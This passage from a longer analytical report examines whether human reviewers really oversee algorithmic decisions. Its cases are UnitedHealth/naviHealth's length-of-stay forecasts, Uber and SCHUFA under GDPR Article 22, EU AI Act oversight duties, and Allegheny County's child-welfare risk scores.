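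Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, as one did, and the algorithm forecasts 17 days for each, or 459 days in total. A 1% target allows 4.6 days beyond that total, and a 3% target allows 13.8. A nursing home association described a patient who needed a drip for 16 days beyond the forecast. That patient alone would put the case manager over either target unless others left earlier than forecast.

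The 2023 target counted short stays, including those of patients who soon go back to hospital, so a quick readmission would presumably have helped a case manager meet it.

Former staff said that missing the length-of-stay target exposed them to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The best-documented example is Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth dismissed in 2023. Lynch said the reasons included missing the target and late paperwork, and she blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. Her case shows that naviHealth used the target to judge staff, but not that missing it was enough to lose a job.

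### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used a tool to deny care nor rewarded staff for doing so. It said that medical directors made adverse decisions by applying Medicare's criteria, and that neither software nor any single performance target determined the outcome. It described the algorithm as a guide to the help a patient might need. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care, and that missing it only led supervisors to look more closely. When patients sued, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the case had no merit.

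Even if all of this is true, the company's target gave the case managers a personal reason to prefer the forecast date, and they assembled the file and wrote the recommendation. A doctor who read every page and exercised independent judgement could still be relying on a file shaped by that incentive. This could weaken the doctor's real authority, which in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on what the overseer knows.

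The doctors' signatures were not always a safeguard either. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred its frontline clinicians from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes, so those requests had to go to a doctor. One current and one former employee said the doctors almost always refused them. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor, but it also said it did not know its denial rates, so it had no figures to counter the employees' account.

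### What the Senate subcommittee found in 2024

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. All three insurers said that their software could only approve requests and that humans made every denial. The subcommittee accepted that this might be true "as a technical matter" but found signs that insurers might be pressing reviewers to follow the software.

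UnitedHealthcare's figures changed the most. The table shows the share of requests it initially refused. Post-acute care covers nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals.

| UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests for prior authorisation | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

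naviHealth took over this work during 2021, so 2022 was its first full year. The timing is suggestive, but these are refusals to admit patients, whereas nH Predict is best known for forecasting how long admitted patients should stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions, and that an internal presentation suggesting otherwise was mistaken. The figures establish that naviHealth's arrival coincided with many more denials. They do not establish how many came from the software, from new instructions or from stricter doctors.

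In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to meeting minutes, cases took less time and staff denied more of them. The company said reviewers were now finding evidence for denial that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be right, and it would make the tool useful. But if software mainly shows reviewers reasons to deny requests, they may deny more patients even when they check each reason honestly.

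Reviewers at CVS could see what the predictive tools had recommended. CVS said it did not direct them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients who appealed nH Predict denials won about 90% of the time. Many people have since repeated this as the algorithm's error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, points out that the figure covers only denials that patients appealed, and that, according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

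People who appeal may have stronger cases, more energetic relatives or a nursing home more willing to do the paperwork than people who don't. The sickest patients may have been the most clearly entitled to care, but they can be the least able to appeal. So the reversal rate among appealed denials could be higher or lower than it would be for the rest.

The share of wrong denials is lowest if every patient who did not appeal was rightly refused, and highest if every one of them was wrongly refused. Both limits are correct only if a successful appeal proves an error.

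| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans | 20% | 80% | 16% | 96% |

The second row uses Potter's figures, and the third uses figures from a congressional letter that ProPublica reported in 2023. Even the lower limits are a little uncertain, because a patient can win an appeal by supplying a document the first reviewer never had.

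Inspectors at the US health department avoided this problem by examining a random sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019, whether or not anybody had appealed. They found that insurers should have approved 13% of these requests because they met Medicare's rules. Over a full year, that would be almost 85,000 requests. The 13% rate is compatible with 80% or 90% of appeals succeeding. If 12 of every 100 denied patients appeal and 10 win, the total reaches 13% with only three wrongful denials among the other 88. However, the sample covered all kinds of care, and the inspectors named post-acute care as one of the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

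Patients who win an appeal can be denied again. A former naviHealth case manager told STAT that as soon as a patient won, her supervisor had her request new records so that the company could start another review. She said the company then nearly always issued a second denial. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals but lost a third days after his second win. naviHealth responded that patients' circumstances change, for example when a family installs a ramp, and that it sometimes disagreed with the appeal reviewer. Bent's case would appear in a log as two reversals, even though they gave him only a little more time.

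Newer data have the same ambiguity. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* reproduces a 2026 letter to Humana that cites new reports from inspectors. By June 2024, Humana was refusing 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, up from 6.3% in 2022. The letter adds that "almost all" of the initial denials were later overturned, but does not make clear whether this means all denials or only those that patients appealed.

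### The lawsuits in 2026

Lawsuits against UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna were still pending in September 2026, according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were real.

The UnitedHealth case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old whose family paid for nearly a year of care after his coverage stopped. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts. In February 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead, Law360 reported. The surviving claims, which concern breach of contract and good faith, rest on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to decide what it means for a physician to make one.

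On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records. According to Law360, these include material on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement. The law firm ArentFox Schiff calls the order broad in its commentary *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, but the court granted the patients' request only in part, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

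The patients still have to persuade the court to let them sue as a class. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for their expert evidence on that question to 14 September. By August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a defence about the premiums patients had paid (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

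The case against Cigna is more directly about review time. The Hospitalist reported that two members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, accuse the company of breaking a California rule that requires a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. They cite the average review time of 1.2 seconds.

### What the new rules ask of a reviewer

Medicare's regulators tightened their rules before the Senate report. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances. They may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but they cannot end payment on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient, so a signature is not enough. The Senate subcommittee objected that regulators had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the clinician's reassessment.

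California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. If an insurer's doctor signed such a denial without opening the patient's file, the insurer would have trouble defending it under the Act. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so the insurer's records are still needed to show whether the doctor considered this material.

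In 2025, Texas prohibited insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly, and let its insurance commissioner audit how they use such systems. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's law comes closest to requiring that the doctor have authority to decide, but a duty to be independent does little to help a doctor whose file comes from a case manager with a 1% target. A law aimed at that problem would ban adherence targets for everyone who contributes to the decision.

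Medicare is extending prior authorisation to part of its traditional programme, which has used it sparingly. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of services that regulators consider prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Technology companies screen the requests with AI and other tools, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies employ these clinicians and earn a share of any spending averted, although Medicare also adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work.

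### Records that would show a review took place

Review time is the easiest test to apply, and it is enough for PxDx because no doctor can assess a patient in 1.2 seconds. A longer time proves much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An insurer that knew regulators were checking could also add a delay before the "submit" button worked.

Access logs are better because they can show which of the patient's records, if any, the doctor opened before signing. In van Terheyden's case, a log would presumably have shown that the first Cigna doctor never opened the test result. Logs could also test the complaint that a naviHealth doctor was not reading the case managers' notes. They would not show whether a doctor who read the notes felt free to act on them.

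To find that out, an insurer could insert known errors among the cases and count how many the doctors reject. It should then compare doctors and case managers who have an adherence target with those who don't. If both groups notice the errors but only those without a target act on them, the problem is pressure rather than inattention.

An auditor of nH Predict could also measure the gap between each patient's forecast date and the day payment stopped. Recovery times vary widely, so if doctors judged patients individually, those gaps should vary too. Many denials within a day of the forecast would suggest that the forecast was setting the date, as it seems to have done for Walter. His case alone cannot establish a pattern, especially since reporters chose it because it was striking. naviHealth also told its staff to time their reviews around the forecast, which would by itself cause some denials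 to cluster near that date. The auditor would therefore need to check whether patients whose payments stopped on the forecast date had recovered as well as those whose payments stopped later.

Insurers already have most of this information, but Medicare does not collect it. When regulators drafted new reporting rules, commenters asked them to require insurers to report how they reached each decision, which software they used and who took part. The regulators replied that the information was not valuable enough to justify the extra work for insurers. In their 2026 letter, the senators asked Humana for some of this information, including how many of its reviewers are doctors and how often patients who win an appeal receive another notice ending their coverage.

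## European courts and the test of real human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a dispute over whether Uber's staff had really reviewed cases before the company closed drivers' accounts for fraud. Uber said that its staff checked every case. The court wanted evidence that the checks had influenced the outcome, and Uber had too little for three of the four drivers. No American court has yet decided the similar question of whether insurers' doctors really reviewed the denials they signed.

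The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone.

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal consequences for them or affect them about as seriously. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a ruling on credit scores by the EU's highest court, quotes the regulation's examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

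An organisation may still let a computer make a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that a law authorises with safeguards, or that the person has explicitly consented to. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

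Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation needs no exception if an employee takes a real part in the decision. Adding an employee at the end of the process may therefore be cheaper than complying. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that, read literally, such rules let an organisation avoid them through any nominal human involvement.

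European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in guidelines they last revised in February 2018. As Metikoš (2023) summarises their standard in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber rulings, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a symbolic role is not enough. The GDPR also requires organisations to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with its basic principles, so an organisation that claims human review should expect to have to prove it.

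### Uber's fraud reviewers in Kraków

Uber had closed the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. The App Drivers & Couriers Union backed the drivers. Uber told the court that software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of an operational risk team then made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output. Uber said that the team, which worked in Kraków, investigated every alert by hand, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

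Nominally, this was an approval gate, with reviewers who could clear the driver. The lower court had accepted Uber's account, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Uber had not explained how its reviewers influenced the decisions. The court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them respond. It also had no examples or figures of cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. According to the AI Incident Database, Uber also had not made clear what qualifications its reviewers had.

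The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had told the driver which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that its staff had held a personal interview beforehand. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Uber had to show what the Kraków staff had done, but it described a procedure without showing how anyone had followed it. The judges therefore did not have to find that the staff never opened a file. Placing the burden of proof on Uber seems right, since a driver cannot prove what staff in another country did.

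The ruling suggests that Uber could have succeeded with evidence that staff contacted drivers before deciding, or perhaps with documented cases in which a review changed the outcome. Neither would be conclusive, because staff can interview a driver after making up their minds, and a few changed outcomes reveal little about the other reviews. If reviewers cleared 5 of 1,000 flagged drivers, that would prove they could clear people, but not that they had properly examined the other 995 cases. A better record would show, for each driver, what the reviewer consulted besides the software's alert and why the driver's explanation did not change the result.

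The court issued two linked judgments the same day. One concerned requests for information from six other Uber drivers, and the other concerned requests from three drivers at Ola, a rival company. According to WageIndicator, the Ola drivers wanted to know about their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated journeys. Across the rulings, the court treated several routine processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and fraud scores. The companies could not have avoided this finding by adding reviewers like those in Kraków, because nobody could sensibly approve each ride offer before a driver sees it.

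### A review can cost a driver an explanation

Drivers subject to solely automated decisions also won the right to an explanation. Metikoš reports that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weights at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could protect trade secrets, but not by withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

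The court limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost on the request for information. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person finally makes, and that people have just as much interest in understanding such a decision. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

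Under the Dutch reading, a company that proves its review was real avoids both Article 22 and the duty to explain its algorithm. A driver may learn in an interview what the accusation is, but not how the software produced it. That makes it harder to check whether the reviewer relied too much on the software.

### Suspending first and reviewing later

A separate complaint led to a far larger penalty on 17 August 2026, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL, the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the unlawful decisions were temporary suspensions for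 suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports Uber's reply that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review. Uber also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count excludes other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and courts often reduce or reverse such fines.

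Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a question of fact, while the dispute over temporary suspensions is more about when human review happens. Requiring a human to approve a permanent closure can prevent the closure, but by then the driver has already been unable to work. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. If the suspension is itself a significant decision, a review some days later comes too late to prevent it.

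Uber could fairly argue that a dishonest driver might go on cheating passengers while waiting for a reviewer. That is a reason to have reviewers available at short notice, but a sudden loss of income is still significant.

The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International is now suing Uber over pay and ride allocation. In a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it alleges that Uber makes both kinds of decision without human intervention and has no valid exception under Article 22. In preliminary figures, the foundation's economists estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the court agrees that Article 22 covers pay, Uber will have to find an exception that applies or set fares differently, because it could hardly have people review every fare.

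### A credit score that settles the outcome

Uber claimed that people made its decisions, while SCHUFA, a German credit agency, claimed that it made no decisions. SCHUFA gives its business customers scores that predict, for example, whether someone will repay a loan.

A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

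The German court that heard her case worried that nobody would then have to explain the score. SCHUFA would not owe her an explanation because it was not the decision-maker, and the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. The court referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in December 2023. The case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

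The EU court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that treating the score as mere preparation would create "a risk of circumventing" Article 22, and that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

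This test measures real rather than formal authority. A loan officer may be free to lend to somebody with a low score, but if that almost never happens, the score in effect determines the outcome. The ruling also places responsibility on the company that calculates the score, which is the only one that can explain it.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and the overall rate of agreement between scores and decisions can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 score below a bank's cut-off. The bank refuses 196 of those 200, and also refuses 240 of the other 800 because of their income or debts.

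| | Applicants | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the cut-off | 200 | 196 | 4 |
| Score above the cut-off | 800 | 240 | 560 |

The bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, although its decisions match the score in only 756 cases overall, or about 76%, which seems to show a fair amount of independent judgement. The refusal rate matters more for protecting people with low scores, and the EU court relied on this kind of pattern. It does not prove that the score caused the refusals, because the bank might have refused the same people for other reasons. To find out, the bank could have staff assess a sample of applications without seeing the score.

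Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, to software that scored job seekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had ruled that Article 22 did not cover the software because advisers at the public employment service made the final decision. The higher court set that ruling aside because whether Article 22 applied depended on how strongly the advisers relied on the score. According to Green, the employment service had described its algorithm as a mere "second opinion". Under the SCHUFA test, that description matters less than how advisers use the score. Early figures showed that caseworkers in Polish job centres changed their profiling system's results less than 1% of the time, so that system would have been hard to defend as advice.

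### The powers in Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 asks whether a person really took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about whether a person is able to intervene. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

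- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

An overseer who can override an output effectively has a deciding role, and one who can use the stop button has a halting role. Someone who could only record objections would normally have too little power to satisfy the article. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

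Article 14 of the AI Act generally does not require anyone to approve an output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore give its loan officers an override button and train them to use it, but still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the officers never looked at a file.

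These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Until then, people affected by most of these systems will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and rules for particular sectors.

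### Account suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

Platform workers should get more specific protection sooner. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This applies to temporary suspensions as well as permanent closures, so software could no longer suspend a driver and leave the review until later.

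Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. Such protection would help reviewers like naviHealth's case managers, who said they could lose their jobs for keeping patients in care too long.

The directive gives platform workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported. This largely deals with Metikoš's complaint for these workers, because they no longer lose the explanation when a person makes the final decision. They can also ask the platform to review a decision, and it must reply within two weeks.

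| Rule | Power the overseer needs | Must a person act before the decision takes effect? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | To change the decision | Yes, unless an exception applies | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | To override an output or stop the system | Usually not | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | To override automated decisions | Yes, for restricting, suspending or closing accounts | National laws due by December 2026 |

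Even when a rule requires a human to make the decision, that person can do little more than sign it. If a platform's staff approve every suspension that the software proposes, courts will probably need the kind of evidence the Amsterdam judges asked Uber for to tell whether the review is real.

### What regulators ask about authority and logs

Two regulators have published detailed advice on producing such evidence. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, distinguishes permission to overrule an algorithm from the practical ability to do so. In one of its examples, a manager sees that the software has linked a poor performance rating to the wrong employee, but nobody has shown the manager how to change it. Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule an algorithm if they work in a strict hierarchy or if their employer punishes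 mistakes harshly.

The draft suggests asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. It also suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they see has done something suspicious. The authority sets no minimum time for a review because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers too little time.

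The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* goes further on the power to stop a system. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, but it is not a formal test of compliance. Its questions on authority cover whether the job description explicitly allows overrides, and whether operators who suspect a wider fault can halt the entire system without risking reprisals. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer who warned the head of her department, had no power to halt that system.

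The EDPS also wants a formal way to settle disagreements between a person and a system that reports high confidence in its output, with senior managers involved if necessary. This may be sensible for difficult cases, but it could weaken the overseer's authority. If every disagreement goes to a manager, the overseer can no longer replace the system's decision and can only record an objection for someone else to act on.

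The checklist's items on records cover several kinds of evidence:

- a log of every override, with analysis of the reasons
- rates of agreement and disagreement with the system
- audits of a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes
- planted errors, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond.

If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about five of the wrong ones. A careful auditor can use the sample to estimate how many errors got through, including those in decisions that nobody overrode. Planted errors instead show how many mistakes the operators notice. An institution that kept only the override log would learn neither, and it would repeat the imbalance in the Polish system, which recorded disagreement in more detail than agreement.

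The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human correction is not fit for use. European guidelines treat a reviewer who almost always agrees with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated. An organisation could therefore be criticised for either a high or a low override rate. Both warnings are reasonable, but as with VioGén in Spain, a regulator cannot tell from the rate alone which one applies.

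### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks human oversight has a more basic problem than poorly designed reviews. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, because they accept bad advice, reject good advice and tend to make results worse when they override the algorithm.

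He concludes from this that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, and officials adopt software they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. The requirement also shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the city's police leaders had chosen to use it.

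*State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 sentencing case, shows how oversight can make a court more comfortable with a doubtful tool. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a tool meant to improve sentencing is pointless if it never changes a sentence.

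He would make institutions justify a system before they use it. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

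### Whether testing is an adequate answer

The Dutch authority cites Green's article but still offers advice on making human intervention meaningful, and the EDPS agrees that oversight cannot make up for bad system design. Their advice assumes that training, time, authority and regular tests can make reviewers considerably better. Green calls the limit of such improvements "an open empirical question". He sees promise in having people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion, but doubts that design or training can solve the whole problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff they then ask to find its mistakes.

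That objection is weaker when reviewers have information the algorithm lacks. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes software that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late after a dentist appointment. A manager can correct that error without being better than the software at assessing performance in general.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 workers, 50 of them wrongly, and a manager clears 20 of the 50 after checking for approved absences, leaving 30 errors. If the manager also clears 40 correctly flagged workers because they seem like good people, the total rises to 70, more than the 50 errors there would be with no review. Green's evidence suggests that the second pattern is common. An employer can find out which pattern its reviewers follow by planting errors and auditing a sample of decisions, and could limit overrides to cases where the reviewer has new information.

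Institutional approval can also give false reassurance. A cabinet committee approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading submission, and ministers later used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. Public review would have made the legal advice harder to hide, but only if officials had disclosed it. Approval can also become outdated. ICE used 19 versions of its detention tool in about four years, so the public would have learned little from a single pre-launch review about the version that stopped recommending release. The EDPS asks institutions to reassess their oversight whenever they update a system, and Green's proposal would need a similar rule.

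Green and the regulators both want to keep human oversight and to have evidence that it works. They differ mainly over what should happen when nobody has tested it. An EU institution using the checklist would note the gap and try to close it, while under Green's proposal a government agency could not start using the system. If Uber had faced a similar rule, it would have had to show what its Kraków reviewers contributed before the software flagged anyone, rather than in court after the drivers had lost their accounts.

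## Child-protection staff who overruled wrong scores

Child abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, appear to be an exception to Green's conclusion that people rarely correct algorithms well. They use a risk score when they decide which families to investigate. A technical fault made many scores wrong for about a year and a half after the tool's launch in August 2016, but staff still investigated many of the high-risk families whose scores were too low.

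### How the score enters the decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool can affect only reports that staff are free to dismiss. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate alleged physical or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports, about four-fifths of the total, which include those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use.

The tool's first version used county records on child welfare, crime, public benefits and behavioural health. It estimated how likely each child was to be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and to enter foster care within two years if it did. It converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw the highest score for any child in the report. A second version, introduced in late 2018, predicts only removal from home. The county's human services department describes this as the chance of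 safety problems so serious that a judge orders the removal within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, watched staff at work in July 2021. A caseworker gathered information, judged the risk to the child and recommended whether to investigate, and only then ran the tool. A supervisor read the file and the score and decided whether to investigate. A caseworker who disagreed with the score could only advise the supervisor, and one described having "very limited power."

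If the foster care score is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the label and documents the reasons. Between 2016 and 2018, supervisors dismissed reports on 21% of the children who met this threshold, although the fault sometimes hid the label from staff. Polish job centre staff, who also had to justify their overrides, changed fewer than 1% of results.

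### What staff did with wrong scores

The scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zero for information the county held. For example, a parent with several earlier cases might have appeared to have none. The county disclosed the problem and recalculated the scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the recalculated ones. They used data from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding reports with no score, reports the law required staff to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports with 27,575 records of individual children. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, although the recalculated score could still misjudge a family.

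The main measure was how often staff chose to investigate. The study grouped reports by the score staff saw and, within each group, compared the investigation rates for reports whose scores were correct, too low and too high. If staff had only followed the score, all three rates would have been the same.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, child-protection staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators' later findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among the investigated families in that score range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

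Staff did use the tool to some extent. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the rate for families who met the threshold of 18 rose from 58% to 71%.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

The same researchers later reanalysed the fault with a regression model in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They counted 10,946 reports after the launch, and their figures imply that staff saw exactly the right score in only 22% of them. The score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, but the error was usually small.

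Among reports that should have had the same score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the displayed score was too low than if it was correct. A low score is hardly a reason to investigate, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low probably looked more worrying in ways that the score did not capture.

Staff may therefore never have noticed that a score was wrong. They could have given it little weight and judged the family on everything else they knew. The child is protected either way, but knowing which happened would help predict how staff would respond to a different fault. If an error affected families who otherwise looked ordinary, staff might have no other reason to doubt the score.

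The evidence on false alarms is much more limited. The fault hid the mandatory label from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have carried it, and staff investigated these about as often as reports with the label. But it added the label by mistake to only 41 reports. In the 2020 study, staff investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled reports, compared with 66% of all labelled ones. With so few reports, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

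In their 2022 analysis, Fogliato and colleagues instead saw a hint of automation bias. Staff seemed more likely to investigate a family with a mistaken label than a similar family without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met their threshold for statistical significance.

Staff clearly kept the authority to investigate a family with a low score. It is less clear that they kept as much authority to leave a family alone when the tool called for an investigation. At the time, only this second kind of override went against a default.

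### Racial gaps with and without staff

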